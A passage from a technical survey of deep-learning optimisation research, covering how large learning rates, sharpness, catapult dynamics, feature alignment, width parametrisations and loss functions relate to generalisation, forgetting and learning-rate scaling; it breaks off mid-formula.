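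A network of 12,960 weights was trained on MNIST at 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and the runs were ranked by various measures. The ranking by sharpness dimension agreed best with the ranking by generalisation gap, whereas s₁, the counterpart of top curvature, had a weak negative correlation with the gap. In a network of 278,800 weights, sharpness dimension was best over the full grid, but an older measure based on the path of training was slightly better when only the learning rate or only the batch size varied. With GPT-2, a language model of 124 million weights, variants of sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations across three optimisers. Under AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap in loss, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps.

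This evidence is correlational. It also concerns the generalization gap rather than test loss, and a model that has learned little can have a small gap and a high test loss. Experiments that change curvature directly are a better test of whether curvature matters.

### Flatness and forgetting

Low curvature has a more obvious benefit when someone changes the weights after training. Developers usually fine-tune a language model on new data after its main training (pretraining), and the model then forgets some of what it learned. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by roughly ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian of that loss. The same change in weights therefore raises the loss less in a flatter model. This follows from the definition of curvature and doesn't depend on a theory of generalisation.

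Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by pretraining language models of 60 million weights at different peak learning rates and then fine-tuning them on computer code. Models pretrained at higher rates forgot less for the same amount of learning. Forgetting kept falling beyond the rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss, so a model that was worse before fine-tuning could be better after it. Rounding the weights to four bits also did less damage to models pretrained at higher rates, up to the highest rate tried, ten times the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss.

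The curvature measurements fit the explanation. Curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights fell steadily as the peak learning rate increased. The quadratic formula usually overestimated the forgetting, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. Shortening the learning-rate decay at the end of pretraining also reduced forgetting. Forgetting was lowest when the decay covered the last 5% of training, the shortest period Watts and colleagues tried, although 20% gave the best pretraining loss.

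Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same connection in published checkpoints of larger models. They estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In two models, one with 3 billion weights and one with 8 billion, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to decay. They also fine-tuned checkpoints of the smaller model from different stages of training, and forgetting jumped when the decay began. They describe this evidence as correlational because they did not train the models themselves.

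These results concern a benefit other than lower test loss, and the two can conflict, as the peak learning rates of Watts and colleagues show. A high rate does not have the same advantage during fine-tuning itself. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned models with about a billion weights to the same training loss, those fine-tuned at higher rates forgot more.

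## The view that large steps learn better features

Another view attributes the improvement to the input features the network learns, whereas the flat-minima view attributes it to how the loss responds to changes in the weights. A very wide network trained with small steps roughly keeps the tangent kernel set by its random initial weights, so its hidden layers barely adapt to the task. A step size above the stability limit forces the kernel to change, because training would otherwise diverge. On this view, the change favours directions that matter for the task, so the network does better on unseen data.

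The kernel does have to change, but the change need not help. If its outputs start at zero, a fully trained linear model predicts

f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y,

where X stands for the training inputs and y for their targets. Suppose a catapult simply divided the whole kernel by five. The curvature λ would drop to a fifth of its value, but the two factors of five in the formula would cancel and every prediction would stay the same. To improve the predictions, a catapult has to change the kernel's shape as well as its size.

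### Which inputs a network responds to

Zhu and colleagues measure features with the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. It uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input, not the weights, so it captures how strongly the prediction reacts to each part of the input. For m examples it is the matrix

G = (1/m) Σ_α ∇f(x_α) ∇f(x_α)ᵀ.

If the inputs are x₁ and x₂ and the target is 2x₁, the target's gradient is (2, 0) everywhere, so the true matrix G* has a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. If a network has instead learned 2x₁ + x₂, its gradient is (2, 1), and G has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). The diagonal holds the squared sensitivity to each input, so the 1 in the bottom right corner shows that the network's output depends on x₂, which does not affect the target.

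AGOP alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, each treated as a list of numbers. Here it is 16/(5 × 4) = 0.8. It would be 0.5 for a network that used both inputs equally, and 0 for one that used only x₂.

In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on 2,000 examples, each with 100 random inputs. The target was x₁x₂, so the other 98 inputs were irrelevant. They set the learning rate to half the full-batch stability limit and varied the batch size. A network equally sensitive to all 100 inputs would have an alignment of 0.14.

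| Batch size | Test loss | AGOP alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 (full batch) | 0.74 | 0.81 |

This is a large improvement in test loss rather than accuracy. A network that always output zero would have a loss of about 1, so the network trained on full batches explained only about a quarter of the variation in the target, while the one trained on batches of five explained more than half. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to catapults, which small batches trigger more often. At a learning rate one-fortieth of the stability limit, where they expected no catapults, batch size made little difference. But lowering the learning rate also weakens the effect of the gradient noise that small batches add, so this comparison can't separate the effect of catapults from that of noise.

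The full-batch runs with repeated catapults have no sampling noise, so noise can't explain their results. On the x₁x₂ task, Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate six times in 400 steps, up to 80. Test loss fell and alignment rose as the catapults accumulated. They found the same pattern with two other polynomials and with four image datasets, where they measured classification error instead of loss.

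For one target, the length of the input vector divided by √d (where d is the number of inputs), repeated catapults improved neither alignment nor test performance. The true matrix for this target is a multiple of the identity, so every direction matters equally. This result fits the explanation and means that the benefit depends on the task having irrelevant directions.

It is less clear that better alignment *causes* the lower test loss. Alignment and test performance were also correlated across seven optimisers, but AGOP depends only on the function the network computes. A network that approximates the target more closely, for whatever reason, will usually have gradients closer to the target's, so high alignment may be little more than another sign of a good fit.

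The problem is worse for images because nobody knows the true function, so Zhu and colleagues used the AGOP of a stronger network instead, such as a Wide ResNet with 97.2% test accuracy on photographs of house numbers. It isn't surprising that networks more like this accurate one are also more accurate.

Smaller initial weights can also produce these features. When Zhu and colleagues made the initial weights ten times smaller than usual, the networks reached higher alignment and better test performance than those with multiple catapults.

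### Aligning the kernel with the targets

Kernel-target alignment measures the shape of the tangent kernel directly. It is

KTA = yᵀΘy / (|y|² ‖Θ‖),

where ‖Θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the kernel's squared entries. With two training examples and kernel eigenvalues of 4 and 3, ‖Θ‖ is 5. The alignment is 0.8 if the targets lie along the top eigenvector and 0.6 if they lie along the other. Multiplying the kernel by a constant has no effect. Since errors shrink fastest along the leading eigenvectors, a well-aligned kernel learns its targets quickly, and some theoretical bounds on test error are lower for it too.

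In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge*, Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, using full batches and squared error. All runs started from the same weights and stopped at roughly the same training loss. Runs with larger learning rates ended with higher kernel-target alignment. Convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a small language model fine-tuned on film reviews showed the same pattern.

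Most of the increase in alignment came while the curvature was falling. In one run, alignment rose by 0.029 over six steps as the curvature fell, then fell by 0.021 over the next fifteen as the curvature rose again.

Jiang and colleagues tested for cause and effect using the central flow, a continuous-time model of gradient descent at the edge of stability. The model averages out the swings across the valley but keeps their lasting effect, a penalty on curvature. When they removed the penalty partway through training, alignment ended up lower than when they kept it. This is better evidence than a correlation, at least for the link from lower curvature to higher alignment.

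They also analysed a two-layer linear network, and that case makes the mechanism visible. Assume that all its hidden neurons have come to compute the same function, apart from a constant factor. Two quantities then describe the network: the length c of the output weights, and the list v of the first layer's responses to the m training examples. The outputs are cv, and the kernel is

Θ = (c²A + vvᵀ)/m,

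where A holds the inner products between the inputs. The c²A part depends only on the inputs, but once the network fits the data, v is proportional to the targets, so the vvᵀ part points exactly along y.

In this setting the curvature is approximately proportional to c². When the curvature exceeds 2/η, the swings push c down, and v has to grow to keep cv equal to y. Jiang and colleagues prove that |v|²/c² increases over each period when the curvature falls, under assumptions that include a single unstable direction. Doubling the learning rate halves the value at which c² settles. Because cv must still equal y, this doubles |v|² and quadruples the ratio.

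In the same example, halving c and doubling v raises the kernel-target alignment without changing the network's output on any training or test input. Kernel-target alignment is therefore open to the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against curvature, that it can change when the network's function does not. In line with this, Jiang and colleagues found that kernel-target alignment jumped at the edge of stability in their linear network but AGOP alignment did not rise significantly, so the two measures of "better features" are not interchangeable.

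The improvement in test loss was also small. At equal physical time, the loss was 1.211 at a learning rate of 0.8 and 1.199 at 1.2, a difference of 1%.

### Threshold neurons and sparse features

Training with small steps may fail to learn some useful features. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 computes max(0, x − 1), which turns an input of 0.4 into 0 and an input of 3 into 2. Such a threshold neuron can block weak noise and let strong signals through. Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, studied simplified two-layer networks on a two-class task and found a sharp transition at a learning rate of η = 8π/d², where d is the input dimension. For d = 100 this is about 0.0025. Below this rate, the networks failed to learn the threshold. Every run covered the same physical time (learning rate times number of steps), so undertraining does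 not explain the failure.

In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) observed that when networks are trained with mini-batches at large but common learning rates, the weights can jump from one side of a valley to the other while the loss stays roughly constant. The longer training stayed in this phase, the sparser the network's internal representations became, even though no penalty in the loss encouraged sparsity. They attribute the sparsity to the gradient and the mini-batch noise acting together.

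"Sparse" here describes the hidden layers, where few neurons respond to a given input. Sadrtdinov and colleagues looked instead at how many features of the *input* a network uses. They built a two-class task in which every example consists of 16 pairs of numbers, and any one pair determines the class. After training, they tested the network on examples with one informative pair and the other 15 placed on the boundary between the classes, where they carried no information.

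Networks trained at small learning rates had similarly low accuracy on all 16 pairs. Networks trained just above the convergence threshold specialised in a subset of the pairs and remained specialised after fine-tuning at a small rate. Specialisation was strongest at the starting rates that gave the best test accuracy. At still higher rates, accuracy fell on both single pairs and complete examples. The sparsity of input features therefore rises and then falls as the learning rate increases, whereas earlier studies had reported that sparsity only increases.

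For photographs, Sadrtdinov and colleagues used frequency bands as a substitute for features. Low frequencies hold gradual changes across an image, and high frequencies hold fine detail. They removed all but one band from each CIFAR-10 test image and checked whether a ResNet-18 could still classify it. At small learning rates, the network relied about equally on all the bands, though slightly more on background colour and low frequencies. At rates just above the convergence threshold, its accuracy was much higher on the middle frequencies than on the others. Earlier work had found these frequencies important for generalisation, so the selection does not appear random.

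The 16-pair task can't show the risk of specialising, because every pair is as valid in the test data as in training. Sadrtdinov and colleagues acknowledge that features in real data may predict the training labels but fail on new data. A network that relies on a few such features would do worse than one that relies on a wider range.

### The order of learning

Using artificial data that contain two different patterns, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) prove in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* that a large initial learning rate can help because of the order in which the network learns the patterns.

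The broad pattern is a flat boundary between two noisy clouds of points in d dimensions. It is easy to fit, but locating the boundary accurately takes many examples. The narrow pattern consists of three nearly identical directions, the middle of which belongs to a different class from the other two. The network has to arrange its neurons precisely to fit this pattern, but needs only a few examples to learn it. In the simplified version of the theorem, 20% of the examples contain only the broad pattern, 20% only the narrow one, and 60% both.

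At a small learning rate, the network quickly memorises the narrow pattern. That pattern is enough to give the right answer on the 60% of examples that contain both, so their gradients shrink before the network has learned much about the broad pattern from them. It then has to learn the broad pattern from the 20% of examples that contain only that pattern.

At a large learning rate, noise keeps switching neurons on and off, so the network can't maintain the precise arrangement needed to learn the narrow pattern. It therefore learns the broad pattern from every example that contains it, which is 80% of the examples. After the learning rate drops, it also learns the narrow pattern.

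In the full theorem, the examples with only the broad pattern make up a share p ≈ d/(2m) of the m training examples. That is about d/2 examples, too few to locate a boundary in d dimensions. The network trained with a small learning rate has a test loss of at least order p. The network trained with a large rate that is later lowered has a test loss of at most order p√(d/m), up to a logarithmic factor. With 100 training examples per dimension, the second bound is a tenth of the first, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor. The same bounds hold for classification error.

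Li and colleagues give one of the few proofs that a large learning rate lowers test loss, but the rate acts through Gaussian noise that their algorithm adds to every update. The proof doesn't use the stability limit. They also show that a small rate achieves the same guarantee if the algorithm adds noise inside the network and later reduces it. The theorem therefore can't explain gains in full-batch training.

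An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested the idea by adding a small patch that a network could memorise. About 64% of the training images had the patch added, 16% were replaced by the patch alone, and 20% were unchanged. A Wide ResNet trained at a small rate learned the patch almost at once, and its accuracy on clean images was 70%, compared with about 83% when the training images had no patches. With a large initial rate, the network learned the patch only after the rate was lowered.

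These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Sadrtdinov and colleagues. In the theorem, the large-rate network does better because it learns both patterns, while the small-rate network relies too heavily on one. In the 16-pair task, the large-rate network does better because it uses fewer features than the small-rate network, which uses them all.

The accounts also conflict over which patterns a network learns first. Li and colleagues expect a network trained at a large rate to learn the easy patterns first and the harder ones after the drop. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found the preference for middle frequencies before any drop, and argue that a large rate can favour more complex features if they predict the class better. Part of the disagreement may come from the data, since the artificial patterns differ in difficulty by design, while the 16 pairs are all equally hard.

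### Shortcuts in the training data

Researchers can most easily check whether networks trained with large steps learn the right features when they know which features are wrong. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used data with a shortcut, a simple feature that predicts the class in training but not in the test set. In one set of handwritten digits, colour matched the digit in 97.5% of the training images but was uninformative at test time. They trained most networks at a constant learning rate until the networks classified every training image correctly.

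The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across learning rates. For the faces, this is the accuracy on the group of images that the network classified least accurately.

| Data and network | Shortcut | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ResNet-18 | Colour | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Photographs joined to digits, ResNet-18 | Digit | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Photographs joined to digits, fully connected | Digit | 35.2% | 35.4% |
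| Faces, vision transformer | Hair colour | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Larger rates generally gave better results, although the fully connected network gained almost nothing on the joined images. Barsbey and colleagues did not report how these rates compare with 2/λ₀, so "large" here means large relative to the other rates they tried.

Their explanation depends on cross-entropy loss. A network picks up the shortcut early at any learning rate, and then gets the few examples that contradict it wrong. Large rates make the outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in these mistakes. Suppose the correct class's output is 1 higher than the other class's on ordinary examples and 1 lower on the 2.5% that contradict the shortcut. The contradicting examples then contribute about 10% of the total loss. If all the outputs become five times larger, these examples contribute 95%. Training then focuses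 on them, and the network has to find another feature. At a small rate, they have less influence on training, so the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

Test accuracy correlated strongly with these examples' peak share of the loss during training. But this mechanism can't explain the gains that Lewkowycz and colleagues found with squared error.

It also differs from Li and colleagues' account, in which a large learning rate stops the network from learning the patch. Here the network learns the shortcut and later drops it. Both accounts could be right for their own data, since a colour is easy to fit, while Li and colleagues designed their patches to be hard to separate.

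Barsbey and colleagues suspect that ordinary photographs also contain hidden shortcuts, such as typical backgrounds. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained at higher learning rates relied less on the background and more on the outlines of objects. The example images are less convincing than the averages because they come from cases that most high-rate networks classified correctly and most low-rate networks misclassified.

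On the coloured digits, small batches, high momentum, weight penalties and sharpness-aware minimisation each brought the best accuracy to within three points of that achieved with the best learning rate. Sparse hidden activations appear to be a by-product, since test accuracy started to improve at learning rates too low to make them sparser.

The training data are also favourable to this mechanism, because the true feature predicts every label and some examples always contradict the shortcut. If the shortcut held for every training example, the network would make no confident mistakes that push it away from the shortcut. A large step could then just as well produce a network that relies on the shortcut alone.

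### Which examples gain at the edge of stability

For a network that relies on colour, a correctly labelled digit in the wrong colour resembles a labelling error. Training that pushes the network to fit such examples helps if their labels are right, but makes it memorise mistakes if they are wrong. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) found in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* that training at the edge of stability speeds up the learning of mislabelled examples.

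Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers to tell cars from trucks, using full batches and squared error. When the curvature first reached 2/η, they continued training two copies of the network. One kept the learning rate η and stayed at the edge of stability, while the other halved the rate and left the edge. Since the copies were identical up to that point, the change in rate must have caused any later difference. The training set included four groups of 50 images: typical images, images close to the class boundary, images with wrong labels, and correctly labelled images that the researchers had shifted far from the other class.

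At equal physical time, the copy at the edge had lower training loss on the mislabelled and shifted images, but higher training loss on the typical and boundary images. Large steps redistributed learning between examples instead of improving it for all of them.

A group of images gains if its combined gradient points along the top eigenvector of the Hessian and stays large. Kwag and colleagues tested each condition separately. When they shifted the outlying images by the same distance but in random directions, the gradients no longer lined up and most of the advantage disappeared. When they switched to cross-entropy, the gradients of the shifted images shrank once the network classified them confidently. The mislabelled images, whose gradients stayed large, were then the only group to gain.

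The effects on test data are preliminary and come from single runs. With cats and dogs, boundary images dominated the top eigenvector, and the network at the edge better resisted small, deliberately misleading changes to boundary images in the test set. When Kwag and colleagues moved the artificial outliers farther out, so that the outliers dominated the eigenvector instead, the network that had left the edge was more robust. The same learning rate can therefore help or harm the same kind of test image, depending on what else is in the training set.

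## What width, parametrisation and the loss function change

Very wide networks can train well at high learning rates, depending on the loss function and on how the initial weights and learning rates scale with width. In the solvable network, however, the catapult disappears as the width n goes to infinity with the number of steps fixed. That result alone would suggest that large steps help only because real networks are finite, and that the benefit fades as networks grow.

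### Three parametrisations

*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) treats a parametrisation as a choice of powers of the width. Each weight matrix has one power for a fixed multiplier, one for the size of its initial weights and one for its learning rate.

Most practitioners use the standard parametrisation. It draws each weight with a variance inversely proportional to its neuron's number of inputs, and applies a single learning rate to the whole network, which developers retune for each network size. Lewkowycz and colleagues used the neural tangent parametrisation for their solvable network, in which the initial weights are of order 1 and a fixed factor of 1/√n scales down each layer's output. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) introduced the maximal-update parametrisation, or μP, which starts with smaller output weights and gives input,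 hidden and output layers different learning rates.

The table shows how these quantities scale with n under plain SGD. The weights include the fixed factor of the neural tangent parametrisation so that the columns are comparable.

| | Standard | Neural tangent | Maximal-update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial hidden weights | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Initial output weights | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Input-layer rate | η | η | ηn |
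| Hidden-layer rate | η | η/n | η |
| Output-layer rate | η | η/n | η/n |
| Stability limit on η | order 1/n | order 1 | order 1 |

The limit shrinks in the standard parametrisation because the tangent kernel includes the squared length of the last hidden layer's activations, which is a sum of n terms of order 1. So λ₀ grows in proportion to n, and 2/λ₀ falls as 1/n. The other two parametrisations divide the output layer's learning rate by n, which cancels this growth.

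Yang and Hu sorted parametrisations by how networks behave at infinite width. Under some, the network enters the kernel regime, where the hidden activations stop changing, while under others it keeps learning features. The neural tangent parametrisation leads to the kernel regime, as does the standard one at stable learning rates, but μP networks learn features at any width. Developers can tune the learning rate on a small μP network and reuse it on a large one. According to *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), earlier work showed that this works for language models the size of GPT-3.

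### The gap between theory and practice

According to this theory, a very wide network in the standard parametrisation has no good learning rate. The outputs diverge if the rate shrinks more slowly than 1/n as the width n grows, and the network becomes lazy if the rate shrinks like 1/n.

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) points out that in practice the best learning rates often shrink only like 1/√n, where n is the width. In theory, going from width 256 to 16,384 should cut the rate by a factor of 64, but a 1/√n rule cuts it by only 8. The learning rates published for the GPT-3 family fall roughly like n^(−0.65), although batch size and depth also changed between those models.

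The 1/n limit comes from a short calculation. Let x be the activations of the last hidden layer, n numbers of order 1, and let χ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. One SGD step on a single example changes the output weights by −ηχx, so the output for the same input changes by

−ηχ|x|².

Since |x|² is of order n, a single step with a learning rate proportional to n^(−α) changes the output by order n^(1−α). At width n = 10,000, that is about 1 for α = 1 and about 100 for α = 1/2.

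### Why cross-entropy tolerates growing outputs

Haas and colleagues resolve the puzzle by tracing how an output of 100 affects the next gradient. Under squared error, χ is the output minus the target, so an error of 100 makes the next gradient a hundred times larger. The update from that gradient produces an error of about 10,000, and the update after that produces an error of about a million.

Under cross-entropy, χ is p − y, where p holds the class probabilities that the softmax function computes from the outputs and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Every entry of χ lies between −1 and 1, however large the outputs become. When the outputs are large, the gradient vanishes on examples the network gets confidently right and has its ordinary full size on those it gets confidently wrong, so a large error does not lead to ever larger ones.

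The outputs no longer set the limit, so the hidden layers do. At the start, the derivative of the output with respect to a hidden neuron is of order 1/√n, because the output weights are. A step therefore changes each hidden neuron's input by about

n^(−α) × n^(−1/2) × n = n^(1/2−α),

where the last factor n again comes from the squared length of the incoming activations. At α = 1 and a width of 10,000, this is 0.01, and it shrinks further as the network grows. At α = 1/2 it is of order 1 at every width, so the hidden layers keep learning features. At α = 1/4 it is 10 in the first layer where this happens and 100 in the next, and the growing activations then enlarge the gradients too.

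| Learning rate n^(−α) | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| α at least 1 | Stable, but features stop changing as n grows | The same |
| α from 1/2 to just below 1 | Outputs, activations and gradients diverge | Outputs grow like n^(1−α), while loss, gradients and activations stay bounded |
| α below 1/2 | Outputs, activations and gradients diverge | Outputs, activations and gradients diverge |

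Haas and colleagues call the middle regime under cross-entropy "controlled divergence". They prove its properties for fully connected networks with at least two hidden layers, a smooth approximation of ReLU and a fixed number of SGD steps. For α below 1/2 they give a heuristic argument. The input layer does not benefit, because an input has a fixed number of entries and the factor n is therefore missing. At α = 1/2 the input layer's contribution shrinks like 1/n.

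*Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026) derives a much stricter limit for cross-entropy from the points in the complex plane where the loss becomes singular. In effect, a step is safe if it shifts one output relative to another by no more than π. In the paper's small experiments, no network failed below this limit, and many trained without failing above it. A wide network in the controlled-divergence regime would far exceed the limit, because its shifts are of order √n.

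### The measured exponents

Haas and colleagues trained fully connected networks with up to ten layers and widths up to 16,384 on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and artificial data. They used either Adam or momentum-free SGD, with no weight decay or learning-rate schedule. They also trained GPT models with six Transformer blocks, from 30 million parameters at width 256 to 1.4 billion at width 4,096, each on about 1.4 billion tokens. Most runs passed over the data once. For the fully connected networks, the exponents mainly describe *training* accuracy after that pass. In the GPT runs, training and validation loss were nearly the same, so the exponents hold for both.

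| Network | Optimiser | Loss | Largest stable rate | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep fully connected | SGD | Squared error | 1/n | 1/n |
| Deep fully connected | SGD | Cross-entropy | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| One hidden layer, artificial data | SGD | Cross-entropy | Constant | Constant |
| Linear, 3 or 4 layers, digits | SGD | Cross-entropy | Constant | 1/n |
| Deep fully connected | Adam | Cross-entropy | Not sharply defined | About 1/n |
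| GPT | SGD | Cross-entropy | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| GPT | AdamW | Cross-entropy | About 1/√n | About 1/√n |
| GPT, fixed normalisation parameters | AdamW | Cross-entropy | About 1/n | Closer to 1/n |

A network with one hidden layer has no n × n matrix that could blow up, which is why it tolerates a constant rate.

The linear networks remained stable at learning rates that did not shrink with width, but they performed best at rates that shrank as width grew. The same happened when Haas and colleagues trained only the output layer of a ReLU network and left the hidden weights at their random values. Neither kind of network gains much from changing its hidden layers, so the higher rates seem to help ordinary networks by letting them learn features.

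Further experiments tested whether bounded gradients are what matters. When the network was trained on the squared error of its softmax probabilities, large outputs produced vanishing gradients instead of large ones. The best learning rate went back to 1/n on the artificial data, but on CIFAR-10 it shrank more slowly, closer to 1/√n. Normalising the outputs before applying squared error had a stabilising effect similar to cross-entropy's and also allowed rates of order 1/√n.

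Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the loss function matters less. A learning rate of η moves every weight by roughly η, so the output of a layer that sums over n activations changes by order ηn. Hidden layers can therefore learn features at rates of order 1/n. The best rate for the GPT models trained with AdamW was higher than this, which Haas and colleagues attribute to trainable scale parameters in the normalisation layers. Each of these parameters multiplies a single number and needs a rate that doesn't shrink with width. Fixing them at their initial values moved the best rate towards 1/n.

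If cross-entropy helps by allowing features to develop, its advantage over squared error should shrink in μP, where features develop under either loss. It did in eight-layer networks trained with SGD. Cross-entropy gave much higher training accuracy in the standard parametrisation, but squared error was slightly better in μP. Using Adam instead of SGD also made the gap much smaller in the standard parametrisation. The comparison used the best learning rate for each width but only one epoch of training, so it can't separate the effect of better features from that of faster fitting.

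### Can a catapult explain the gap?

A catapult lets a network train above 2/λ₀, so it might seem to explain the high rates on its own. In the standard parametrisation, the two-layer linear network with a target of 0 obeys

f′ = (1 − ηλ + η²f²) f and λ′ = λ + ηf²(ηλ − 4),

with λ₀ close to n. Its catapults lie between η = 2/n and η = 4/n. They double the largest workable rate, and in the ReLU networks of Lewkowycz and colleagues they multiply it by about six. But a constant factor cannot turn 1/n into 1/√n. Simulations by Haas and colleagues at many widths confirmed that the largest stable rate of this network shrinks like 1/n.

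In μP, the width drops out of the equations altogether. With an error of χ = f − y, the curvature changes as

λ′ = λ + ηχ(ηχλ − 4f),

so it can change substantially in a single step, however wide the network is. In the neural tangent parametrisation the output first has to grow to order √n. The slow build-up of the catapult is thus a product of the parametrisation as well as of the width.

Finite-width effects matter in shallow networks. With cross-entropy, networks of three or four layers stayed stable at constant learning rates over a wide range of widths, although theory predicts that they eventually become unstable as width grows. On CIFAR-10, the largest stable rate of the three-layer networks began to shrink only at width 16,384. An early instability subsided as more hidden neurons became inactive. Deeper networks had too many layers to stabilise, and the predicted 1/√n scaling appeared.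 In one shallow set-up, Haas and colleagues extrapolate that the theoretical exponents would appear only at a width of about 40 million, so a scaling law that fits every practical width may still not hold in the infinite-width limit.

### Can weak alignment explain it?

The factor n in the one-step calculation depends on the assumption that a layer's update points in the same direction as the activations it later multiplies, so that n products of the same sign add up to order n. If the update and activations are unrelated, the signs are random and the sum is only of order √n. The outputs would then stay bounded at learning rates up to 1/√n, regardless of the loss function.

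Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, suggested that alignment may weaken over long training. In their language-model experiments, setting learning rates on the assumption of no alignment gave slightly lower evaluation loss in several parametrisations, but assuming full alignment kept the best learning rate more nearly constant across model sizes.

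Haas and colleagues object that Everett and colleagues measured alignment for the whole weight matrix. The random initial weights dominate that matrix and hide the alignment of the updates. They measured the accumulated updates ΔW separately in GPT models, using

‖ΔW x‖ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖x‖),

where ‖ΔW‖ is the operator norm, the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector, after adjusting for its dimensions. Alignment fell somewhat during about 2,000 batches, but it depended very little on width.

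Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with LLaMA-type language models. In their measurements, the updates were strongly aligned only early in training, and later the alignment was weaker in wider networks. They attribute this to large batches. In a batch of B examples, each example's output is changed by its own gradient and by interference from the other B − 1 examples. In a layer with n inputs, each interfering term is only about 1/√n as strong as the example's own term, but B random terms add up to about √B times a single one, so interference dominates once B is much larger than n. Their batches held about a million tokens, and their layers had at most about 6,000 inputs.

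Part of the conflict comes from the choice of norm. Kosson and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. For an n × n update with random entries unrelated to the activations, their measure is about 1/√n, while the operator-norm measure is about one half at every width. So the operator-norm result alone cannot rule out weak alignment. Haas and colleagues have more direct evidence from the size of ΔW x. In hidden and output layers, it stayed constant across widths when the learning rate shrank like 1/n, as full alignment implies. But they show this only for the first 700 batches, the length of their warmup.

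Newer work falls between the two positions. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes alignment exponents that rise above the random value of 1/2 during training but typically stay far below 1. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found that an exponent of 3/4 fitted its measurements, which gives hidden-layer rates proportional to n^(−3/4). Weak alignment therefore poorly explains why outputs don't blow up in the first steps, but it may well affect the best learning rate over a long run.

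With weight decay, the learning rate alone no longer determines the step size late in training. Under AdamW, the size of an update relative to the weights eventually settles at a value proportional to the square root of the product of the learning rate and weight decay. Dividing the learning rate by 16 and multiplying the weight decay by 16 therefore makes early updates smaller but leaves their eventual relative size unchanged. Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred well between widths with this adjustment and poorly when they left the weight decay unchanged.

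### Catapults under logistic loss

The catapult theory for squared error relies on the loss having minima at finite weights. Logistic loss has no such minima if the network can classify every training example correctly, because scaling up the correct outputs always lowers the loss.

*Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) therefore begins with data that no model can fit, two examples with the same input and opposite labels. For a linear model with one weight w, the average loss is lowest at w = 0, where it is log 2 ≈ 0.69 and the curvature is 1/4, so the stability limit is 2/(1/4) = 8. Because the gradient is bounded, the run doesn't diverge above this limit. At η = 12, the weight ends up alternating between about 2.6 and −2.6, and the loss stays near 1.36.

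Adding a linear hidden layer makes a catapult possible. Huang and colleagues prove that over some range of learning rates the loss rises and then falls, while the kernel's eigenvalue drops and settles below a bound inversely proportional to η. Experiments on another small non-separable data set gave the same pattern. These phases do not apply if a straight boundary can separate the classes, because the minimum is then infinitely far away. Huang and colleagues also report that networks tended to generalise best in the catapult phase on practical classification tasks.

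*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* covers a case closer to practice, in which no straight boundary separates the classes but the network can still fit them. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and the middle one belongs to a different class from the other two. The network is

f(x) = max(0, wx + b) + max(0, −wx + b) + g.

Unlike the squared-error network, this one has no maximum trainable learning rate from some starting points, and an arbitrarily large rate leads to an almost perfect fit in two steps. With w = 0.2, b = 0.1, g = −0.1 and η = 64, the total loss starts at 1.94. The first step overshoots and raises it to 23.9, because the network now confidently misclassifies the middle point. Only that point has a sizeable gradient, so the second step corrects g alone, and the loss falls to 0.0005. At η = 256, the loss rises to 96 and then falls to about 10⁻¹⁴.

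Training from other initialisations fails when a large step pushes both neurons into a dead region, where they output zero for every example and the loss never falls below 1.91. In a test with 16 hidden neurons on two handwritten digits, 23 of 30 runs fitted the data, and the other seven ended with every hidden neuron inactive.

This example offers no support for the idea that large steps find a better classifier. Among the constant-rate runs that stay in the region where a perfect fit is possible, the network's function approaches

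f(x) = (2|x| − 1) log(ηt) + (1 − |x|) log 3

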